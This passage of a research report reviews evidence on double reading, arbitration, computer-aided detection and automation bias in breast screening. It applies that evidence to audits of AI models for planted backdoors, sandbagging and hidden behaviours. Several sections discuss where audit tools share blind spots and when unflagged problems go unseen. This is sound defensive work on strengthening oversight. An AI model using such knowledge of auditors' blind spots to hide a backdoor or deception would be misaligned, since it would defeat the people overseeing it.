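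*Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) combined 17 studies comparing double reading with single reading. Double reading generally increased both the cancers found and the recalls. With arbitration, it raised the odds of finding a cancer by 2% to 15% (the 95% confidence interval) and lowered the odds of a recall by 4% to 8%. The effect on recalls varied considerably between studies.

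A later review, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019), estimated that double reading with arbitration or discussion finds 497 cancers per 100,000 mammograms, compared with 460 for single reading. Double reading also reduced *interval cancers*, which are found between screening rounds, from 220 to 172 per 100,000. Recalls rose by 8%, which could be chance. Most of the evidence came from X-ray film, which digital images have since replaced. The Commission's experts recommended double reading only conditionally and were almost evenly split on whether its benefits were small or moderate.

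The largest set of digital results comes from *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), which covers 805,206 women in England. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration cut this to 4.08%. The programme found 7,055 cancers, including 627 that only the second reader had flagged. Compared with the first reader alone, the full process found about 10% more cancers with 14% fewer recalls. The true gain in cancers is a little smaller, because a first reader working alone would also have found any cancers that they flagged but arbitration wrongly dismissed.

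In the Dutch region, which had no arbitration, the second reader added 82 cancers to the first reader's 616, a gain of 13%. The second reader also added 530 false alarms to the first reader's 2,312, which is between six and seven more false alarms for each extra cancer.

The extra cancers may also matter less than the others. In the English data, invasive cancers that only the second reader flagged averaged 14.2 millimetres across, compared with 16.7 for the rest, and tended to be lower grade. More of the extra cancers were also still confined to the milk ducts. Finding such cancers early may save lives, but some of them would never have caused harm.

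### Why two readers miss the same cancers

If each reader misses 30% of targets and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But a faint tumour is faint for everyone, so a target that one reader misses is one that the other is likely to miss too. If *m* is each reader's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

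With *m* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.4, both readers miss 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21, or 17.4%, of findings. The second reader catches 42% of the first reader's misses, compared with 70% if *r* were 0.

*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for estimating the real correlation. It covers 401,682 English women whose two readers did not see each other's decisions. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 6,856 of the women at that screening, at the next one or in between. The first reader had passed 3,343 of these women as clear and the second had passed 3,187. If the misses had been independent, both readers would have passed about 1,554 of them. Both actually passed 2,925, which gives a correlation of 0.8.

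That estimate is too high for visible cancers, because many of these tumours were too small to see at the time or did not yet exist. The next screening found 2,504 of the 6,856 cancers. If we leave those out and assume neither reader had flagged any of them, the correlation falls to about 0.46. It would be higher if readers had flagged some of them, and lower if we could also remove the interval cancers that nobody could have seen. A correlation of 0.4 is therefore plausible, but we have not measured it.

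Shared misses can also make a search look more complete than it is. Both readers flagged 3,251 of the women with cancer, the first reader alone flagged 262, and the second alone flagged 418. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals they missed. If the two readers were independent, both would have missed about 262 × 418 / 3,251, or 34, cancers. Both readers actually passed 2,925 cancers, and even if only one in ten of those was visible at the time, the number of shared misses would be more than eight times that estimate. Similarly, two auditors who report nearly the same problems may have found almost everything, or they may have the same blind spots.

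### What arbitration gives back

False alarms also add up when either reader can raise one. The next table uses the searcher from earlier examples, who finds 70% of targets and raises a false alarm on 20% of clean cases. It covers 10,000 cases, 100 of which contain a target.

| Rule | Correlation between readers' errors | Targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | – | 70 | 1,980 |
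| Either of two readers can report | 0 | 91 | 3,564 |
| Either of two readers can report | 0.4 | 83 | 2,930 |
| Both readers must agree | 0.4 | 57 | 1,030 |
| A third reader settles disagreements | 0.4 | 75 | 1,410 |

When either reader can report and their errors are correlated, the pair finds 13 more targets than one reader but raises 950 more false alarms. A single reader could get most of that gain by being less strict. Assuming the equal bell curves of signal detection theory, one reader who raised as many false alarms as the pair (2,930) would find about 80 targets, so the second reader accounts for only about three of the 13 extra finds.

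Arbitration does better. As in the English programme, it finds more targets and raises fewer false alarms than one reader does. A single reader strict enough to raise only 1,410 false alarms would find about 62 targets, compared with 75 for the pair and their arbitrator. The table assumes that the third reader judges disputed cases as well as any others, which is optimistic because disputed cases are probably harder.

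An arbitrator who sees only disputed cases cannot find anything that both readers missed. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) states that arbitration can reduce recalls but cannot increase the sensitivity of the original readings. Arbitration can also dismiss real cancers. In Norway, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* counted 911 interval cancers. In 117 of those women (12.8%), at least one reader had flagged the mammogram, but a consensus meeting dismissed it. The reader may not always have flagged the spot where the cancer later appeared.

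### Reading the cases in a different order

If two readers miss the same cancers, a programme could try to make their misses differ. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested an easy way to do this with 1,194,147 women at the 46 English centres.

Readers work through mammograms in batches, typically of about 35 women. Laboratory studies had suggested that people detect fewer targets as a session goes on. If that were true of radiologists, two readers who went through a batch in the same order would both be at their worst for the same women. The researchers therefore had a computer randomly choose, for each batch, whether both readers used the same order or one of them started from the end.

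The programme found cancer in 0.88% of women when the readers worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Opposite orders did not increase disagreements either, so there was no sign that the readers' errors had become less alike.

The most likely explanation is that readers were as good at finding cancer in the fortieth woman of a batch as in the first. The share of women they wanted to recall did fall, from 6.4% to 4.6%, but presumably most of the women they stopped recalling had only minimal signs of cancer. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, later used data from the same trial to follow readers through as many as 200 women without a long break, and found that detection still did not fall.

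Many second readers could see the first reader's opinion, but this probably did not hide a benefit, because the result was the same in the 16 centres whose software concealed that opinion. Changing the order did not help because the two readers still had the same images and similar training, so they could still miss the same cancers.

### Do people try less hard when someone else will check?

*Social loafing* is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. It could affect the results above because the English and Dutch studies never had radiologists work alone. They treated the first reader's decisions in double reading as single reading. If first readers try less hard because a colleague will also look, a radiologist working alone would do better than these figures suggest, and a second reader would add less. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that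 radiologists might read differently without a second reader.

Readers might also flag more cases when they know someone else will review them. English first readers wanted to recall more women than the programme finally did, perhaps because they knew arbitration would remove many of their false alarms. A radiologist working alone might be stricter, in which case arbitration would prevent fewer recalls than the comparison implies.

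Cooper and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing second readers who could see the first opinion with those who could not. The results for women at their first screening were as follows.

| First reader's decision | Second reader recalls, opinion hidden | Second reader recalls, opinion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| No recall | 2.33% | 2.32% |

Second readers seem to have copied some of the first readers' decisions to recall women, but seeing that the first reader had cleared a woman did not make them less likely to recall her. When the second reader copies a recall, the two readers agree, so the case may never go to arbitration. Centres that hid the first reader's opinion from the second had slightly fewer recalls and found about as many cancers. However, the first readers at those centres, who had no earlier opinion to see, also recalled fewer women,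 so the centres probably differed in other ways.

A Dutch study described by Cooper and colleagues found a larger difference. Without arbitration, the programme caught 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first opinion and 76% when they could. Recalls were also more common with the opinion hidden, which suggests some Dutch readers deferred to a visible all-clear. Neither study measures loafing directly, since every reader knew a colleague was reading the same case.

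Adding a second searcher was one of the remedies for missing rare targets that reportedly failed in the 2007 luggage experiments. If rarity makes both searchers less willing to report a target, they will tend to dismiss the same doubtful items.

### A second auditor with the same display

The auditors in the sandbagging game worked as a team, so their result doesn't show what a second, separate auditor would have added. The radiology results suggest that how much one adds depends on why auditors miss things.

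Suppose 15% of hidden problems leave no trace in a particular display, and each auditor who uses it also misses 17.6% of the rest, independently of other auditors. Each auditor then misses 30% of all hidden problems, and the correlation between two auditors' misses is about 0.4, as in the earlier example.

| Auditors | Problems that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One | 30% |
| Two with the same display | 17.6% |
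| Three with the same display | 15.5% |
| Ten with the same display | 15.0% |
| Two with different displays whose blind spots are unrelated | 9% |

In this example, a second display can get the miss rate below 15%, which adding more auditors to the first display cannot do. The second display can help even if it is worse than the first. If its user missed half of all problems, two auditors, one on each display, would together still miss only 15%, as long as their misses were unrelated.

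It is hard to ensure that two tools have unrelated blind spots. In *AuditBench*, the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle both failed on the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, perhaps because both used the same 50 prompts. In the crowd survey, people who saw pictures from all nine methods did little better than those who saw pictures from only the best method. Two tools are more likely to complement each other if they use different evidence. For example, one auditor could question the model while another examines its activations on a separate set of prompts.

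A different starting point could also help auditors more than it helped radiologists. The English readers read the images of every woman in a batch, whichever end they started from, but an auditor's starting point may determine which features the auditor reads. In the earlier example with 100,000 features, an auditor who read 1,000 at random had a 10% chance of opening one that revealed the backdoor. A second auditor who reads a different 1,000 raises the chance that at least one of them opens such a feature to 18%, while one who reads the same 1,000 leaves it at 10%.

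It also matters who the second reader is. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a Dutch study of eight radiologists, second readers found 37 additional cancers, and the two breast specialists accounted for 25 of them. The European Commission's experts thought double reading was especially useful where many readers see few mammograms. Auditors have seen very few confirmed hidden problems, so they may benefit more from a second opinion than experienced radiologists do, provided it is independent. The second auditor should therefore write down a verdict before seeing the first auditor's.

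### What should the second auditor look at?

Showing the second auditor only what the first one flagged takes less work. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* explains that in breast screening, a second reader who sees only suspicious mammograms will probably lower the number of recalls, while one who sees only apparently normal mammograms will probably raise it. In Anthropic's search of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, humans reviewed groups of findings that Claude had made. Such a review can remove false alarms, but it can't find a problem that Claude missed. To look for misses, the reviewers would also have to inspect a random sample of what Claude had passed over.

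Auditors also need a rule for settling disagreements. The team can test a suspected backdoor trigger, whereas a third auditor could decide which suspicions of deception deserve a longer investigation. The Norwegian interval cancers are a reason to keep dismissed suspicions on file and reopen them if the model later misbehaves.

### How to find out whether a second auditor helps

To test whether two different tools catch more problems than one, researchers could have several auditors separately inspect the same models with planted problems, some using one tool and some another. They could pair the verdicts afterwards and count the problems that both auditors missed in same-tool pairs and in mixed pairs. Auditors would also inspect clean copies, so that researchers could count the false alarms from each type of pair. If mixing tools brings no advantage, mixed pairs should miss about as many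 problems as same-tool pairs.

Researchers would need about 250 independent planted problems for each type of pair to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 17.4% from 9%, or fewer if both types worked on the same problems. At the sandbagging game's rate of 32 person-hours per model, 250 models would take a human auditor 8,000 hours. AI auditors could do the work, but their errors may overlap either more or less often than those of two people.

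Reduced effort is easier to test. Researchers would give every auditor the same list of features, including some planted ones. They would tell half of the auditors that a colleague will check their work and the other half that their verdict is final, then compare hits, false alarms and time spent on each feature. Detecting a rise in misses from 30% to 40% would take about 360 independent readings of planted features in each group.

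Teams can also measure what a second auditor adds during ordinary audits. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* describes a yearly check in which a screening centre counts the cancers that one reader found and the other missed. These are expected to be about 10% of all cancers found. An audit team could keep the same record for confirmed problems, noting which auditor found each one and with which tool. If the second auditor rarely found anything new, the team could change that auditor's tool or prompts before adding a third auditor.

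## Do marks made by a computer help the searcher?

*Computer-aided detection* (CAD) is software that marks suspicious places on an image for a human reader to check. Some researchers have proposed it as a cheaper substitute for a second reader. American radiologists came to use it on most screening mammograms, but large studies later found that it did not make their readings more accurate.

### Early promise

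The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and the public insurer Medicare was paying for it by 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

The first results looked good. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have prevented 77% of those misses if radiologists had acted on every correct mark. In 2001 Freer and Ulissey tested the software in ordinary screening. Radiologists first read each mammogram without the marks and found 41 cancers, then looked at the marks and found eight more, a gain of 19.5%. The share of women recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

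Joshua Fenton and colleagues, who later studied the effects of computer-aided detection (CAD), thought it had spread on only "tentative" evidence. They thought it had spread partly because the FDA had approved it and insurers paid for it, according to MDedge's *Computer aided detection cut mammogram accuracy*.

### Two large comparisons

In 2007 Fenton and colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 American centres, seven of which had introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, according to NEJM Clinician, the false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8%. The share of positive readings that were right fell from 4.1% to 3.2%, or from one cancer for every 23 false alarms to one for about every 30. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that biopsies rose by 19.7% while the rate of cancer detection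 stayed the same.

Seven centres is a small number, and their radiologists were new to the software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) used more data from a later period, 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers in 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 87.3% in 129,807 read without it (Radiology Monthly, *Computer-Aided Detection did not improve Digital Screening Mammography's Diagnostic Accuracy*, 2015). CAD's only advantage was that radiologists using it found more cancers still confined to the milk ducts (The ASCO Post, *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*).

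England and Jiang (2015), in *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography*, point out that radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD found a smaller share of cancers when they used it. Comparing the same radiologists reduces the concern that CAD looks worse than it is because weaker radiologists may have been more likely to use it. But the patients whose mammograms they read with CAD could still have differed from those whose mammograms they read without it.

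The software did better in a randomised trial. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader using CAD with two readers in 31,057 women. Both arrangements found about the same number of cancers, according to Kunar, Watson and colleagues in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017). A second reader usually finds about 10% more cancers than one reader alone, so the marks may have helped in that trial. The American results show that radiologists did not get the same benefit in routine work.

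### Why the benefit shrank in the clinic

In laboratory tests, computer-aided detection (CAD) can seem to improve detection when it only makes radiologists more willing to recall women. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* reports a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 interval cancers. With CAD, the share of cancers they identified rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but their false alarm rate also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. The d′ calculated from these rates is about 0.5 both with and without CAD, so the radiologists had become more willing to recall women but no better at telling which ones had cancer.

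Marks are also right much more often in a test like this than in a clinic. The software made 340 marks and picked out 16 of the cancers, or one cancer for every 21 marks. At the same rate of 2.8 marks per case, it would make 28,000 marks on the mammograms of 10,000 ordinary women. If 50 of the women had cancer and the software picked out 40 of those cancers, that would be one cancer for every 700 marks. Radiologists would have found most of the 40 anyway. If they missed eight, as Freer and Ulissey's figures suggest, they would have to consider 3,500 marks for each extra cancer found.

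Radiologists in Freer and Ulissey's study dismissed 97.4% of the computer's marks. Because dismissing a mark is nearly always correct, it easily becomes a habit, and the radiologist may then also dismiss the rare mark that matters.

The eight extra cancers in that study may also overstate the benefit. Radiologists might have found some of them on a second look without any marks, and they may search less carefully at first if they know that marks are coming.

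### A right box, a wrong box and no box

Kunar and colleagues ran five laboratory experiments on how wrong marks affect readers. Each had 24 volunteers with no medical training. The researchers pasted images of tumours onto normal mammograms and used a red box as the computer's mark. The table shows the share of cancers the volunteers missed.

| Experiment | How common targets were | No software | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | Software in use, but no box |
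|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one known cancer | 2% | 10.2% | – | – | – |
| | 50% | 0.7% | – | – | – |
| 2: one known cancer | 2% | – | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| | 50% | – | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 3: several kinds of mass | 4% | 20.0% | – | – | – |
| | 50% | 8.5% | – | – | – |
| 4: several kinds of mass | 4% | – | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% |
| | 50% | – | 2.1% | 24.8% | 13.5% |
| 5: several kinds of mass | 50% | – | 2.6% | 17.7% | 14.6% |

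The first experiment had no boxes and showed the usual effect of rarity. In the second, 60% of the cancers had a box in the right place, 20% had one in the wrong place and 20% had none. A correctly placed box helped, but when cancers were rare, volunteers missed 25.8% of those without a box, two and a half times the miss rate of the people who had searched without software. The miss rate for all cancers when they were rare was about 11.5%, so the boxes had not reduced it overall. False alarms stayed below 3%.

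The volunteers had some reason to think that an image without a box showed no cancer. Only 0.5% of those images contained one, compared with 6.4% of images with a box and 2% of all images. Cancers were already rare overall, and they were four times rarer in images without a box, which probably added to the misses.

If the volunteers had kept relying on the boxes to the same degree, the software would have needed to mark about 69% of the cancers correctly to match the miss rate without it. This figure is rough because it compares two groups of people, and people would probably rely more on better software.

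In the third experiment, again without boxes, the volunteers looked for any of four cancers and four benign masses. They missed more targets and raised more false alarms than when they searched for one known cancer, and they again missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare.

The fourth experiment added boxes to this harder task. Wrong boxes now increased both kinds of error. When masses were rare, volunteers raised false alarms on 47.0% of clean images with a box and 32.2% of those without one. Compared with the third experiment, the overall miss rate for rare masses fell from 20% to about 10%, but the overall false alarm rate rose from 13% to about 36%. The d′ calculated from these averages fell from 2.0 to 1.6, so the boxes mainly made people more willing to report a mass.

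Rarity made no measurable difference in the fourth experiment, because the volunteers missed many masses even when half of the images contained one. In the fifth experiment, Kunar and colleagues showed new volunteers only the version with frequent masses, to check whether habits from the long run of rare masses had carried over. The new volunteers missed about as many masses as the earlier volunteers had when masses were rare. False alarms were much less common this time, but wrong boxes still increased them from 6.9% to 11.3%. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people rely on the box because keeping several targets in mind is difficult.

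The boxes also affected how people judged what they found. In the fourth experiment, volunteers who noticed a cancer called it cancerous 74% of the time when there was no box, but only 60% when the box was somewhere else. They may have reasoned that anything the software had not marked was probably harmless.

These volunteers spent only a second or two on most images, and nobody's health depended on their answers. But *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) cites a study of eight radiologists who also detected fewer abnormalities in unmarked areas.

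### When AI suggests the wrong answer

Following a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong is called *automation bias*, a term from aviation research. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a test of it by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories by how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

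| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. The drop in their accuracy from right to wrong suggestions combines the help from the right ones with the harm from the wrong ones, so the harm alone is probably smaller. The suggestions also didn't come from a real AI system, and a product that was wrong 30% of the time might soon lose its users' trust.

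The problem also occurs outside mammography. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but misled them on hard cases.

These radiologists followed the computer's suggestions, whereas earlier radiologists had dismissed 97.4% of CAD marks. One likely reason is how often each group expected the computer to be right. A computer whose last ten suggestions were right deserves some trust, while a CAD mark in routine screening is almost always a false alarm. Auditors could follow wrong suggestions or dismiss correct ones, depending on the tool.

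### Judging before seeing the mark

The FDA requires radiologists to read a mammogram before they see the marks made by computer-aided detection (CAD). *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested whether this order helps. Twenty volunteers searched 1,000 mammograms with CAD's boxes visible from the start. On another 1,000, they answered, saw any box and then answered again. Cancers appeared in 10% of the images.

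Volunteers missed 21% of cancers when they judged each image before seeing the computer's boxes and 29% when the boxes were there from the start. False alarms did not differ reliably. Most of the benefit of judging first came from cancers with a box in the wrong place. When the box was right, judging first made people miss more cancers, 11% instead of 6%, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer. So judging first helps less as the tool improves, and with an excellent tool it might do harm.

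Judging first did not measurably help people find the cancers that had no box. This is a serious limitation because an unmarked target was the most dangerous case in the 2017 experiment with one known cancer.

Critics of the FDA's order think people search less thoroughly at first because they expect marks later. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people covered less of an image on the first look if they knew marks would follow. Kunar argues that the lower miss rate counts against this objection. But the experiment compared two ways of using the software, so it can't show whether people would have searched more thoroughly without it.

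In another experiment, Kunar let volunteers give a first answer and then choose whether to see the boxes, which they chose to do on only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes were always visible, but false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. They did not ask for the boxes significantly more often on images that contained a cancer, so letting them choose did not direct the help to the images where they needed it.

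Making a first judgment without AI doesn't stop people from relying on it afterward either. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who judged mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI output. When they changed a category, they sometimes said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as often said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they usually said it was because they trusted the AI.

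### Warnings, wording and confidence

Kunar and Watson tested whether warnings reduce reliance on the boxes. A mild warning that wrong boxes could cause people to miss a cancer had no measurable effect. They also gave some people a stronger warning that the boxes were often incorrect and told them to ignore the boxes. When half of the images contained a cancer, this group had fewer misses and fewer false alarms after a wrong box than people who had been encouraged to use the boxes. When 10% of the images contained a cancer, the stronger warning reduced false alarms but not misses. The boxes still influenced people who had been told to ignore them.

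A box draws attention, but people also rely on a written message. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, showed mammograms to 152 volunteers, using written messages instead of boxes. Some volunteers saw a message only when the software suspected a cancer. Others saw one with every image, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" for images the software did not flag. People relied more on the software and missed more cancers when every image had a message.

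The volunteers also relied more on the definite message "Cancer Present" than on "Cancer Likely". But the system that showed "Cancer Present" only on suspicious images led to the fewest misses of the four, and false alarms were about equal in all of them. So hedged wording can reduce reliance without improving the search. The group that saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images missed a larger share of the cancers marked with that message than of the unmarked ones. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this.

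Nobody in these experiments saw a numerical score or a reason for the computer's suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident explanations from language models could increase automation bias, but none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly.

### What counts as a mark in an audit?

Auditors of AI models use several tools that work like CAD. A ranked list of features draws attention to the ones at the top, and a suspicion score marks a transcript much as "Cancer Present" marks a mammogram. A feature label written by a language model resembles the category suggested to the radiologists in Dratsch's study, because it offers an answer before the auditor reads the excerpts. If the label is "date formats", an auditor may not notice that half of the excerpts contain the same strange string.

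Searchers are likely to assume that a view without a mark is clean. Suppose ten of 1,000 views show a hidden problem, and a tool marks eight of those ten and 10% of the other 990.

| | Views | Views that reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 107 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 893 | 2 |

An auditor who assumed that every unflagged view was clean would be right about 99.8% of the time but would miss two of the ten revealing views. If those two concern a different problem from the other eight, the auditor would miss that problem completely. Spot checks would not help much, since a random sample of 100 unflagged views would include at least one of the two only about 21% of the time.

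A ranked list can also cause search errors. The unmarked part of a mammogram is still on the screen, but an auditor who works down a list may never open the views at the bottom.

### Showing marks to auditors

The radiology experiments suggest that auditors should judge a view before seeing its label or score. They could read the excerpts, write their one-line note and a verdict, and then reveal the label, which should protect them from some misleading labels. They should also write down a reason whenever they overrule a flag, to avoid dismissing correct ones. Kunar similarly suggests sending some cases to a third party when a mark appears after the first reading.

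Nobody can judge 100,000 features this way, so the tool will still have to choose most of what the auditor reads. The team can mix unflagged views into the short list without telling auditors which ones they are. Auditors then can't assume a view is clean because the tool didn't flag it, but this doesn't help with views outside the list.

For those, the auditor needs to know how much the tool misses. The team can run the tool on models with planted problems and count how many it leaves off the short list. If it leaves off six of 20 independent problems, its miss rate is probably between 12% and 54%. "The list left out six of 20 planted backdoors" is more informative than "the list may be incomplete", which resembles the mild warning that had no effect. But the strong warning didn't reduce misses of rarer targets either, so the miss rate is mainly useful for deciding how much to trust a clean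 result and whether to add a second tool.

Patterson and Kunar's results are a reason not to print "no concern" beside views that a tool has cleared. Leaving the space blank is safer, although people read meaning into that too.

A team can find out how much its auditors rely on a tool by giving them some deliberately wrong marks. One group would read a set of features with no flags or labels. A second group would read the same set with mostly correct marks, but with some revealing features unflagged, some harmless ones flagged and a few labels wrong. If the second group misses more of the unflagged revealing features than the first, the tool has made its users worse at finding the features it fails to flag. The team would need about 100 independent readings of these features in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 10% to 25%.

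Most marks must be correct, or the auditors will learn to ignore them and the test will measure their distrust. The wrong marks should appear only on planted material, since a false label on a real feature could hide a real problem. AI auditors need the same test, because misleading summaries distracted some agents in *AuditBench*, and nobody knows whether making a judgment before seeing the summaries would protect them.

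## What changes when a computer reads separately or sorts the cases?

Computer-aided detection marks places on an image that a radiologist reads anyway. Newer AI systems are accurate enough to do some of the reading themselves, and researchers have tested several ways of dividing the work between AI and radiologists.

In the simplest arrangement, the computer replaces one of the two readers. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on the records of 45,602 women from two London screening centres. They kept the first reader's original decisions, replaced the second reader with Google's AI system, and had 22 present-day readers arbitrate.

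A computer can also sort mammograms, so that its score determines how many people read each one. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the others.

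Radiologists save the most work when the computer clears some mammograms without anyone reading them. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this approach with 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. Mammograms that the software rated low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every mammogram also went through ordinary double reading, so the researchers could identify some of the mammograms that the computer had wrongly cleared.

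The German PRAIM study was larger but changed the reading process less, because two people still read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used AI software with 201,079 for whom neither did. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

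| Study | The computer's role | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI / without | Women recalled, with AI / without | Readings by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Replaces the second reader | 7.8 / 7.6 | 3.9% / 4.2% | 46% fewer |
| MASAI | Determines whether one or two people read | 6.4 / 5.0 | 2.1% / 1.9% | 44% fewer |
| Córdoba | Clears low-risk cases unread | 7.3 / 6.3 | 5.5% / 4.8% | 64% fewer |
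| PRAIM | Tags cases and gives alerts | 6.7 / 5.7 | 3.7% / 3.8% | No fewer |

The rise in cancers found is statistically significant everywhere except London, and recalls clearly rose only in Córdoba. The PRAIM figures depend on a statistical correction. Radiologists could choose their software for each mammogram, and some used the AI software to read the ones it had tagged normal, then switched to another program for the rest. This left fewer cancers in the AI group. Before Eisemann and colleagues corrected for it, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000.

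### Were the extra cancers ones that mattered?

MASAI mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common with fewer human readings. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI. The team had decided in advance to accept any increase below 20%, so the trial succeeded, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

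The hit rate rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while the false alarm rate stayed at 1.5%. The rise overstates the improvement because the hit rate is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, including slow ones that would have stayed hidden for years. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

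The trial also changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the sorting. Radiologists in the AI group saw the risk score from the start and could switch on marks after reading the images themselves. They still used their own judgment. They were told to recall every woman in roughly the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled 38.9% of them.

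Other countries have reported gains too. In Denmark, AI-assisted reading found one more cancer per 1,000 women while recalls fell by a fifth, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. But *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work up to 2025, reports that only one randomised trial, with one AI system, has shown an increase in cancers found.

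### The people who overrule the computer

Warren and colleagues had 39 months of records after each mammogram, so they could check whether the computer had flagged cancers that doctors diagnosed only later. The first reader and the computer together flagged 32% of interval cancers and 34% of those found at the next screening, compared with 15% and 13% for two human readers. Most of this advantage disappeared after arbitration, when the figures were 9% and 8% with the computer and about 6% for both kinds of cancer without it.

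The arbitrators overruled 93 flags on women who did have cancer. Experts had recorded the cancer's true position for 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the computer had marked only the wrong places. An arbitrator could correctly judge the tissue in those places healthy and so dismiss a flag on a woman who had cancer. Arbitrators could also often compare the images with earlier ones, which the software did not analyse, and a cancer that had not visibly changed may have looked harmless. Their job was hard because 93% of the cases they saw were cancer-free. They correctly dismissed about three quarters of the computer's false alarms.

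*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated the same Google system on a larger set of British mammograms. Its simulation estimated a bigger gain, with 17.7% more cancers found when the system was the second reader. The two sets of women differ, but the simulation also had to assume what arbitrators would do, and real arbitrators rejected much of what the computer added.

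People do not always show automation bias. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of screening in practice, one radiologist and a computer found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. Arbitration rose by 38%, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. In that paper's own experiment, when a wrong first opinion came from AI, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high as when it came from a person. The second readers also dismissed a few correct flags. People are sometimes more sceptical of a computer than of a colleague, which helps only when the computer is wrong.

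### Cleared and never seen

In the Córdoba trial, the computer cleared 19,917 mammograms. OncoDaily's summary of the trial reports 252 cancers found by at least one of the two strategies, including 11 in the cleared mammograms. Radiologists reading with AI missed another 13 that ordinary double reading caught, slightly more than the sorting missed. The AI strategy found 54 cancers that ordinary double reading missed.

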